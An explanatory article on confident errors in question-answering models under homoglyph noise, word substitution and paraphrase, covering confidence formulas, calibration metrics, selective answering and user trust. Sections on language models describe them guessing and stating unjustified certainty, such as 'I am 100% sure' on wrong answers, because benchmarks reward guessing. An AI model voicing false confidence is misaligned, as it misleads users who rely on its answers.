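# Confident errors in question answering under character noise, word substitution and paraphrase

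## What is a confident error, and how is a model's confidence measured?

In question answering, a program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In reading comprehension, one form of the task, the program also receives a passage, called the context, and has to find the answer there. Neural networks trained on large collections of such questions do well on clean text but worse on altered text. An alteration may replace a few letters with look-alike symbols, replace some words with others, or rephrase a sentence. Such a change is called a perturbation if the correct answer should stay the same.

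A reading comprehension model gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with high confidence is a confident error, and one with low confidence is an unsure error. Some alterations to the text may produce more confident errors than others. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) compared confident errors under character noise, word substitution and paraphrase. It followed a 2020 preprint, *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*. The conclusions such a comparison can support depend a good deal on how confidence is computed.

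### How the model picks an answer

Examples usually come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of the condensation of water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

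In SQuAD, the answer can be any unbroken run of words (a span) in the passage, with no list of options to choose from. A 150-word passage contains 11,325 spans. Extractive models, which copy their answer from the passage, reduce this to two choices among 150 words, one for where the answer starts and one for where it ends.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for Google's pre-trained language model of the same name. The network turns each word or word fragment of the passage into a list of numbers that reflects the question and the surrounding text. Multiplying that list by a learned "start" vector gives the word a score for being the first word of the answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A separate "end" vector is used in the same way to score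 each word as the last word of the answer. The model returns the span with the highest sum of start score and end score, as long as the end doesn't come before the start. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) had earlier introduced BiDAF, a network with the same kind of output. BiDAF multiplies the start and end probabilities instead of adding the scores, which ranks the spans in the same order.

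A model that answers the precipitation question well puts most of its start and end probability on "gravity". Because the probabilities must sum to 1, some word always has the highest probability, however little the passage helps. In the first version of SQuAD, every question has an answer in the passage, and the model must choose one. For the later version, which includes unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues added a "no answer" option, whose score is compared with that of the best span.

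Measuring confident errors also requires a rule for which answers are wrong. Seo and colleagues describe the strict rule, exact match, which gives the model credit if its answer matches one of the human answers. A softer score, F1, gives partial credit for overlap. Under exact match, "falls under gravity" is an error if no annotator highlighted those three words, although it would mislead nobody. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for each question in the development and test sets, so some of these near misses are counted as correct, but hardly all. A count of confident errors can therefore include harmless ones.

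### Three ways of altering the passage

Wu and colleagues altered the passages but not the questions. They illustrate the three perturbations with one sentence about physics, whose second half is enough to show the differences.

| Version | Second half of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "microscopic conservative forces is described by detailed treatment with statistical mechanics" |
| Character noise | Looks the same as the original on the page, but some letters have different computer codes |
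| Word substitution | "insects conservative troops is referred by detailed treatment with statistical mechanics" |
| Paraphrase | "microscopic conservative forces is described in detail by statistical mechanics" |

Character noise alters letters inside words. Many studies use typing errors, which a reader can see. Wu and colleagues instead replaced 25% of the characters with homoglyphs, symbols that look like another letter but have a different code, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a".

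Word substitution replaced a random 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from which words tend to occur together. Neighbours in GloVe appear in similar contexts but may differ in meaning, so "microscopic" became "insects" and "forces" became "troops". The replacement also ignores the rest of the sentence, so it often breaks the grammar.

Paraphrase rewords the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues ran each sentence through an automatic rewriting system built on machine translation. The system also changed "connection" to "link" in the first half of the physics sentence.

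Every perturbation left the answer itself intact, and paraphrasing also left the entire sentence around it unchanged. However, the rest of the passage did not always keep its meaning. Two annotators examined 100 perturbed SQuAD passages. They could not tell the homoglyph versions from the originals, but they judged that the meaning had survived in 83% of the paraphrased passages and only 65% of the passages with substituted words. Some errors under word substitution may therefore come from passages that no longer support the answer, and it would be a little unfair to count those as model errors.

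### Four outcomes

Once there is a rule for "right" and a threshold for "confident", every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Confidence above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Confident and right | Right but unsure |
| Wrong answer | Confident error | Unsure error |

Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If the model answers "condensation" to the precipitation question with confidence 0.84, that is a confident error, while the same answer at 0.36 is an unsure error. With a threshold of 0.3, both would be confident errors, even though the model hasn't changed. A count of confident errors is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold. Wu and colleagues write of "high-confidence" errors but don't give a threshold in their text.

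### A confidence built from entropy

Neither of the models in their study comes with a single confidence value, so Wu and colleagues made one from the start and end probabilities:

confidence = 1 − (H(start) + H(end)) / 2

H is the normalised entropy of a distribution over the n words of the context:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the words. Dividing it by its maximum, ln n, gives H, which ranges from 0 to 1. The confidence is 1 when one word has all the probability (H = 0) and 0 when all words have equal probability (H = 1).

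For a passage of 150 words, ln n is about 5.01. We assume for simplicity that the start and end distributions are alike, and that "gravity" has probability 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other 149 words. The term for "gravity" is 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.095. The other words together contribute 0.1 × 7.31, or 0.731. The sum is about 0.83. Dividing by 5.01 gives H ≈ 0.165 and a confidence of about 0.84.

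| How the probability lies over 150 words | Highest probability | H | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one word, the rest spread evenly | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 on one word, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 on each of two words | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

In the last row, an even split between "gravity" and "condensation" surprisingly gets a *higher* confidence than a 90% preference for "gravity". This happens because the formula measures how much of the passage the model has ruled out, and going from 150 words to 2 rules out nearly everything. Even an equal split over 12 of the 150 words gets about 0.50. Confidence for the same split also rises with the length of the passage, and in a 1,000-word passage the two-way tie would reach 0.90.

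The odds in that tie are worse than even because BiDAF selects the start and the end of an answer from separate distributions. If each distribution puts half its probability on "condensation" and half on "gravity", three spans tie for first place: "condensation" alone, "gravity" alone, and the whole passage from one to the other. Each has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so an answer given with a confidence of 0.86 can have a probability of only 0.25.

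The BERT models in the study gave only the probabilities of the chosen start and end words, so Wu and colleagues assumed that the remaining probability was spread evenly over all the other words. This assumption turns the third row of the table into the second, so the tie that scores 0.86 when the whole distribution is available, as it is for BiDAF, scores 0.36 for BERT. Because an even spread is the widest possible, the BERT figure is the lowest confidence its probabilities allow. Comparing perturbations within one model is still fairly safe, but comparing BERT's confidence with BiDAF's is not, because part of any gap comes from how the confidence was calculated.

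Averaging the start and end scores also loses some information, though less. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the first word of an answer but only 0.5 to the last, and in each case spreads the rest evenly over the other words. The formula then gives (0.84 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.60. This can happen when the model has found the right place in the text but not where the answer ends.

A simpler measure is the top probability, the highest value in the distribution, which is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in the three rows above. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses both measures and describes entropy as capturing hesitation across the options, and top probability as capturing confidence in the chosen one. With four options, a top probability of 0.25 amounts to a guess. Disagreement between the two measures is also less of a danger with four options, since a two-way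 tie gives an entropy-based confidence of 0.50, the same as the top probability. With few options, the entropy-based figure can even fall below the top probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows this for a decision model with an entropy-based confidence of 0.632 and a top probability of 0.896.

When a model answers with a span of text, its confidence can be measured by comparing complete candidate spans. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Re-Examining Calibration* with a system that searches Wikipedia and then reads what it finds. In one version, they took the ten best spans from each of ten passages per question, added each span's passage, start and end scores, and applied the softmax function to the 100 totals. The confidence in an answer is the resulting probability of its span. If two spans tie, neither can have a confidence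 above 0.5.

### Whether the confidence can be taken at face value

A calibrated model gets 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence right. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated, and a confidence of 0.84 from the entropy formula does not mean that 84 out of 100 such answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated.

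The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.8 and 70 of them are right, its gap is 0.1.

The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer adds 0.81, so the score penalizes confident errors heavily.

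AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

These measures can give very different results. For example, two models might each answer the same ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 0.9 to its six right answers and one wrong answer, and 0.3 to the other three wrong answers.

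| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Confident errors at a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and makes no confident errors, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. Model B is clearly more useful, even though it makes a confident error.

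In a case study on the HotpotQA dataset, Si and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one tuned constant before the softmax step. In the version with 100 candidates, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 41.0 to 12.5 points. But all the confidence values then lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together, so neither errors nor right answers remained above 0.8. Si and colleagues also point out that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, so a small average gap can hide large individual ones.

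Their remedy, MacroCE, averages the gap between confidence and correctness separately for right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two averages. Temperature scaling barely improved this score in the same test (45.7 before, 45.5 after). The wrong-answer half is the model's average confidence when it is wrong. This is arguably the most direct measure of confident errors, and it needs no threshold.

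Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 gets an ECE of zero, with an AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator is more worrying. It bases its confidence only on how hard the question is, so it gives "gravity" and "condensation" the same confidence when they are answers to the same question. Yet it scores 0.01 on ECE, 0.17 on Brier and 0.83 on AUROC, which would look respectable in a results table.

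### A number is not a share

Suppose that two perturbations, P and Q, each go through the same 1,000 questions with one model and one threshold. The figures are invented.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 250 |
| Confident errors | 100 | 90 |
| Confident errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 36% |
| Confident errors as a share of all answers | 10% | 9% |

If perturbation P produces a larger number of confident errors than perturbation Q, but an error under Q is more likely to be confident, either could be said to "lead to" more confident errors. Anyone comparing them needs to say whether they mean the number of confident errors or the proportion of errors that are confident.

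An operator can use the share of all answers that are confident errors to estimate how often users will meet one if they submit text like the test text. The share of all errors that are confident measures what proportion of mistakes would get past a filter that stops low-confidence answers. The number of confident errors is comparable only between test sets of the same size, where it ranks perturbations exactly as the share of all answers does. A perturbation that causes many errors can produce the most confident errors even if most of its errors are low-confidence. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that word substitution gave the most high-confidence errors after training on perturbed text is a claim about number.

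None of these figures separates the errors that the perturbation caused from those the model already made on the clean text. If the model fails on 200 of the 1,000 clean questions, many of those failures will recur under both P and Q. The errors that the perturbation introduced are the flips, questions that the model answered correctly on the original text and wrongly on the altered text. Counting flips requires comparing the model's answers to each question across the two versions.

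### Reading confidence from a large language model

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of pointing to a span. It can phrase the same answer in many ways, so there are no longer 150 candidates from which to compute entropy. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the usual substitutes: the probability of the answer, the confidence stated in the model's output, and the agreement among repeated answers. It also includes a hybrid of probability and agreement.

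Answer probability is the measure closest to what reading comprehension models provide. It is easy to obtain for multiple-choice questions. For example, *Reinforcement Inference* takes the probabilities that DeepSeek-v3.2 assigns to the options and rescales them to sum to 1. For free text, one multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12, though the model was no less sure at any step. Researchers therefore usually normalise for length, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The geometric mean, for example, gives 0.9 in both cases. The probability also applies to only one wording, so "gravity" and "the force of gravity" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. One way round this, which Xia and colleagues test, is to ask the model whether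 its response is true and take the probability of the word "True".

Measuring a model's stated confidence requires only a prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt shows the model its own earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), with no reasoning. Other prompts ask for an answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that this may lead the model to concentrate on the answer it already favours. It also tests prompts that ask for two candidate answers with a probability each, or for a set of candidates whose probabilities sum to 1, so that rival answers also receive some of the probability. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, but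 combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this by running the model several times and averaging the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer.

Agreement measures a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A researcher asks the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and calculates the share of responses that give the most frequent answer. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six out of ten gives 0.6. The count has to treat different phrasings of one answer as the same, because matching the exact text would make the model look less consistent than it is. The paper cites earlier evidence that agreement is often better calibrated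 than stated confidence and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Xia and colleagues list two further approaches, both of which need additional models. One trains a second model to predict whether the first model is right, and the other applies small classifiers to the first model's internal activity.

A threshold of 0.8 can't be transferred between these methods, or from any of them to the entropy formula. If a language model were equally likely to answer "gravity" or "condensation", ten samples would split about five to five and the agreement score would be near 0.5, whereas the formula applied to BiDAF gives 0.86 for an even split. Consistency alone also doesn't guarantee correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges. A model that answers "condensation" ten times out of ten scores 1.0 even if that answer is wrong.

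## Why is a confident error more dangerous than an unsure one?

Wu and colleagues write that a model should not be confident about its errors, but they don't explain why. A wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount whatever the model's confidence. The confidence of an error matters only when a person or program uses it to decide what to do with the answer.

The danger is clearest in selective answering, where the system shows an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. This filters out unsure errors, but confident errors still reach the user and look just like correct answers.

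### Two models with the same accuracy

In an invented example, Model X and Model Y each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong, and the confidence threshold is 0.8. Model X has 20 errors above the threshold and Model Y has 120. To keep everything else equal, each model has 600 of its 800 right answers above the threshold.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reach the user | 620 | 720 |
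| Wrong answers among them | 20 (3.2%) | 120 (16.7%) |
| Right answers held back | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers held back | 180 | 80 |

Without the threshold, one in five answers is wrong for both models. With it, one in 31 of the answers users see is wrong for Model X, and one in six for Model Y. Model Y's users therefore lose 200 right answers for very little extra safety.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model Y has higher coverage (72% against 62%), so an operator who looked only at coverage would prefer it.

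A higher threshold might help Model Y. If most of its confident errors lie between 0.8 and 0.9 and most of its right answers lie above 0.9, raising the threshold to 0.9 largely solves the problem. If errors and right answers are mixed throughout the range above 0.8, a higher threshold removes both. The operator also has to notice the problem, which is hard if the threshold worked well on ordinary text and altered text is not labeled.

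In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from five other datasets. When abstention was based on the model's own probabilities, the system could answer only 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy, because the model was overconfident on unfamiliar input. A separately trained error predictor raised the share to 56%. The questions were unfamiliar rather than perturbed, but a confidence threshold would fail in the same way on perturbed text if accuracy fell and confidence did not.

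### Where the threshold comes from

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 when p(1 + L) > L, so the system should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only above |
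|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits a task where an error loses four times as many points as a right answer gains. Under this scoring, both models get 0 points if they answer every question (800 − 200 × 4). The threshold raises Model X's score to 520 (600 − 20 × 4), but Model Y's only to 120 (600 − 120 × 4).

The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but the system has only the model's confidence. With L = 9, an answer at confidence 0.95 passes the 0.9 threshold, with an apparent expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. If only 70% of such answers are right, they actually average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, and the system should have withheld them. Unsure errors don't lower the score this way because the system already withholds answers below the threshold.

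In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used an equivalent scoring rule with Qwen3-14B, a language model that answered short factual questions from memory. They asked the model whether each of its answers was true, and used 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset to convert the result into a probability. The system gave an answer only when this probability was above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. Across both thresholds, it answered 20.2% of new TriviaQA questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the same filter scored worse than refusing every question. A selector trained to recognise right answers did better on both datasets, but on NQ-Open it also scored worse than refusing every question. Exact-match grading probably makes these results look somewhat worse than they are.

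### Tests that set the loss at zero

The first row of the table describes most exams. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers usually test language models this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Tuning a model to do well on them therefore rewards guessing.

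In one example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, all wrong, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. Anyone who sees all three dates can tell that the model is guessing, but a user who asks once sees a single precise date and no sign of the disagreement.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the rule above solved for L, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points, and 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). Every wrong answer gets the same penalty, whatever the model's confidence. The penalty targets confident errors indirectly, because a model that followed the instructions would abstain whenever its confidence was below t. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) criticize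 right-or-wrong rewards in training on similar grounds and add a Brier score to them. Kalai and colleagues explain convincingly why benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing comes from that incentive.

### How much worse is an error at 0.99 than at 0.6?

A system with one fixed confidence threshold treats all answers above it the same way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, a classic threshold rule from 1970: with a threshold of 0.8, the rule treats answers at 0.88 and 0.96 identically.

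An error's confidence matters when different users need different thresholds for accepting an answer. Users should accept an answer at 0.6 confidence only if the harm from a mistake is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right answer. At 0.99, they should accept it if the harm is less than 99 times the benefit, so an error at that confidence will mislead more of them. Two standard penalties for a wrong answer also rise with its confidence. The Brier penalty is the square of the confidence, and log loss is −ln(1 − confidence).

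| Confidence in the wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

In selective answering, under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, a right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, where τ is the confidence threshold for answering. A wrong answer with confidence q passes every threshold from 0 to q. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, its average loss is the integral of τ from 0 to q, or q²/2, which is half its Brier penalty. The average loss is 0.18 for an error at 0.6 confidence and 0.49 for one at 0.99.

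Log loss penalizes an error at 0.99 confidence five times as much as one at 0.6, compared with 2.7 times under the Brier score, and its penalty has no upper limit. It suits tasks where a single confident mistake could be ruinous, but it is probably too severe for most question answering.

### Confidence responds too little to difficulty

Perturbing a question's text can make it harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. If the two fell equally fast, the extra errors would mostly end up below the confidence threshold. In their preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, and confidence exceeded accuracy most on difficult tests.

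The cleanest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test designed to vary difficulty and little else. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses their age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
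|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the easiest and hardest versions, the actual probability dropped by 82 points, but stated confidence dropped by only 46. The two were more closely correlated in the five models sold as reasoning models, with an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 in the other six.

This does not directly measure confident errors. A stated confidence of 34% is far too high for those questions, but it would still fall below a threshold of 0.8. All but one small model also tended to be underconfident on SAT-EN, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. SAT-EN is the test closest to reading comprehension, but its passages were unaltered, so the results do not show whether confidence is too high on altered passages.

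### What people do with a confident wrong answer

A person, rather than a program, can filter the answers, but only if the model's uncertainty is visible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence score. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so most of its useful information about which answers were doubtful did not reach the participants.

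Longer explanations made participants more trusting but no better at spotting errors. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their trust, as it should. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, but their own multiple-choice answers did not. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. In a much smaller study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants similarly ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's wrong first answer in 9 of 13 cases.

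Language models can also express unjustified certainty in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in its answers to multiple-choice questions in five languages. Strongly worded answers, such as those with "I am 100% sure", were wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. They also note that people rely even more on answers with no phrase of certainty or doubt than on strongly worded ones. An unsure error can therefore be as persuasive as a confident one if it is worded plainly.

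People seem to need someone to tell them the right answers before experience can make them more careful. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, in most cases a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. With feedback after each conversation, participants followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the reliable one. The experiments varied how often the model was right, not how sure it sounded, but they suggest that a user who receives a persuasive wrong answer may have little chance of discovering the error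 later.

When people discover confident errors, they trust the system less afterwards. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out if they were right. For a control group, the confidence scores were informative throughout. A second group saw ten answers with informative scores, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more answers with informative scores.

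The control group bet an average of 7 cents and judged correctly 89% of the time. The group that saw the five confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. In a further experiment, confident errors on mathematics questions also lowered bets on trivia questions, and confident errors on trivia questions lowered bets on mathematics questions, though bets fell less than in the subject where the errors occurred.

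Dhuliawala and colleagues compared confident errors with unsure *right* answers, not with unsure errors, but their control condition allows an indirect comparison. About 30% of the answers in that condition (roughly 18 of 60) were wrong, all with confidence between 20% and 55%, yet participants still learned to place higher bets. Unsure errors evidently did not stop them trusting the system, whereas five confident errors were enough to reduce trust in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because the group that saw confident errors also saw three or four more errors in total.

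### When an unsure error is no better

A confident error is more dangerous than an unsure one only if someone uses the system's confidence. If a system shows every answer in the same plain wording, Model X and Model Y both deliver 200 wrong answers and do the same harm. Many ordinary conversations with language models are probably closer to this than to selective answering. Displaying uncertainty doesn't always help, either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them detect its errors.

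Abstaining also carries a penalty, which the scoring rule above set at zero. If each abstention loses c points, a confident error loses L and an unsure error loses c, so the confident error is worse by L − c. Model X therefore stays ahead of Model Y as long as giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, which may not be true in an emergency. The penalty also lowers the sensible threshold for answering to (L − c)/(1 + L). When L is 4 and c is 1, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

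If a person needs two minutes for each question that the system withholds, Model X creates almost 13 hours of work per 1,000 questions and Model Y just over 9. More than half of Model X's hours go on answers that were right. A perturbation that makes a model unsure of nearly everything could easily cost an organisation more than one that causes a few confident errors.

Low confidence in right answers also harms users. In the betting game, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after five unsure right answers, and 4.0 after five confident errors. The drop in trust was clearly larger after confident errors, but the drop in earnings was nearly the same. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that overconfident AI led people to follow bad advice and underconfident AI led them to ignore good advice. In its first experiment,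 the estimated loss of accuracy was larger for underconfidence (9.1 against 6.2), though the margins of error overlap.

The danger also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a system to spread a falsehood needs a confident error, because the threshold would stop an unsure one. But lowering the system's confidence is enough to put it out of action, even if its answers are right. If altered passages pushed all 1,000 answers below the threshold, the staff would face more than 33 hours of extra work without a single confident error.

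## Which kind of perturbation produced the most confident errors when the three were compared?

Word substitution produced the most confident errors in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, but only among models trained on perturbed text. Among models trained on clean text, character noise caused the most errors and the most uncertainty, but Wu and colleagues don't state in the text which perturbation produced the most confident errors. They show the confidence results in a chart without giving the counts. They do give the number of errors in every condition, which is enough to test some of their conclusions.

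### The models and their training

BiDAF used ELMo, a pre-trained network that represents each word using its letters and the surrounding text. The other model was BERT-large, the bigger of BERT's two original versions. Wu and colleagues started from Hugging Face's *bert-large-cased-whole-word-masking-finetuned-squad*, a published copy already trained to answer SQuAD questions, and trained it for two more passes through the data in each condition. Every BERT model in the study was therefore trained on clean SQuAD passages first, including those listed below as trained on fully perturbed text. Wu and colleagues mention no earlier SQuAD training for BiDAF.

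Wu and colleagues tested both models on SQuAD, and BERT also on TriviaQA. TriviaQA pairs existing questions and answers with documents found afterwards, so a passage may contain the answer without supporting it. They used the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, which is about as large as SQuAD, and removed answers without evidence. Passage lengths differ greatly between the two datasets, and the entropy-based confidence depends on passage length, so a given score doesn't mean the same thing in both.

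For each dataset, Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model on clean passages only. For each kind of perturbation, they also trained one version on data with half the examples perturbed, one on data with all of them perturbed, and one on a combined set, twice as large as the others, that contained every passage in both forms. They perturbed every test passage. In their paper, "amount of perturbation" refers to the training data, not to how badly each passage was damaged.

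As far as the description shows, a model trained on one kind of perturbation was tested only on that kind, which is the most favourable test for such training. If an operator trains a model on homoglyphs, users may still send text with other kinds of perturbation.

BERT and BiDAF are old models, but researchers still use models of BERT's type to study perturbations. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) starts with such models on SQuAD because their strong, stable results make the effect of a perturbation easier to isolate. It reports that their errors carry over to a significant degree to FLAN-T5, a Google model that generates its answers, and to large language models, but this result does not show how confident the models were in those errors.

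### How many errors each perturbation caused

Each number below is a count of wrong answers. The "original text" column applies only to models trained and tested on clean passages.

| Model and dataset | Training text | Original text | Character noise | Word substitution | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD | Clean | 1,732 | 4,028 | 2,981 | 1,766 |
| | Half perturbed | – | 1,931 | 2,858 | 1,951 |
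| | Fully perturbed | – | 1,856 | 2,941 | 1,966 |
| | Combined | – | 2,176 | 2,876 | 1,951 |
| BiDAF with ELMo, SQuAD | Clean | 3,732 | 7,879 | 5,039 | 3,737 |
| | Half perturbed | – | 3,115 | 4,855 | 3,706 |
| | Fully perturbed | – | 3,794 | 4,832 | 3,656 |
| | Combined | – | 2,911 | 4,730 | 3,723 |
| BERT, TriviaQA | Clean | 6,089 | 7,608 | 6,575 | 6,120 |
| | Half perturbed | – | 5,908 | 6,796 | 5,924 |
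| | Fully perturbed | – | 5,880 | 6,890 | 6,007 |
| | Combined | – | 5,963 | 6,823 | 6,081 |

Wu and colleagues don't state the number of test questions, but for SQuAD it can be inferred. In a separate analysis, they divide BERT's answers under paraphrase into right and wrong, and report that the larger group held 82% of them. BERT made an average of about 1,909 errors under paraphrase across the four kinds of training. If these errors are the other 18%, there were about 10,600 questions. The same calculation for the other perturbations and for BiDAF gives between 10,400 and 10,600. This fits the dataset, since Rajpurkar and colleagues set aside a tenth of the SQuAD articles for development.

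On 10,500 questions, BERT trained on clean text got about 16.5% wrong with the original passages, 38% under character noise, 28% under word substitution and 17% under paraphrase. The order was the same for BiDAF and on TriviaQA.

Training on perturbed text changed that order. BERT's errors under character noise fell from 4,028 to 1,856 when all the training passages contained such noise. Its errors under word substitution barely changed, from 2,981 to 2,941, and on TriviaQA they rose from 6,575 to 6,890. Word substitution caused the most errors in every condition with perturbed training data, for both models and both datasets. It would therefore also produce the most *confident* errors if the same share of errors were confident under each perturbation.

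Paraphrase had little effect before training, and after BERT was trained on it, errors on SQuAD rose from 1,766 to 1,966. Wu and colleagues report no statistically significant results for word substitution or paraphrase and conclude that neither perturbation was aggressive enough. Paraphrasing that targeted the most important words did more damage.

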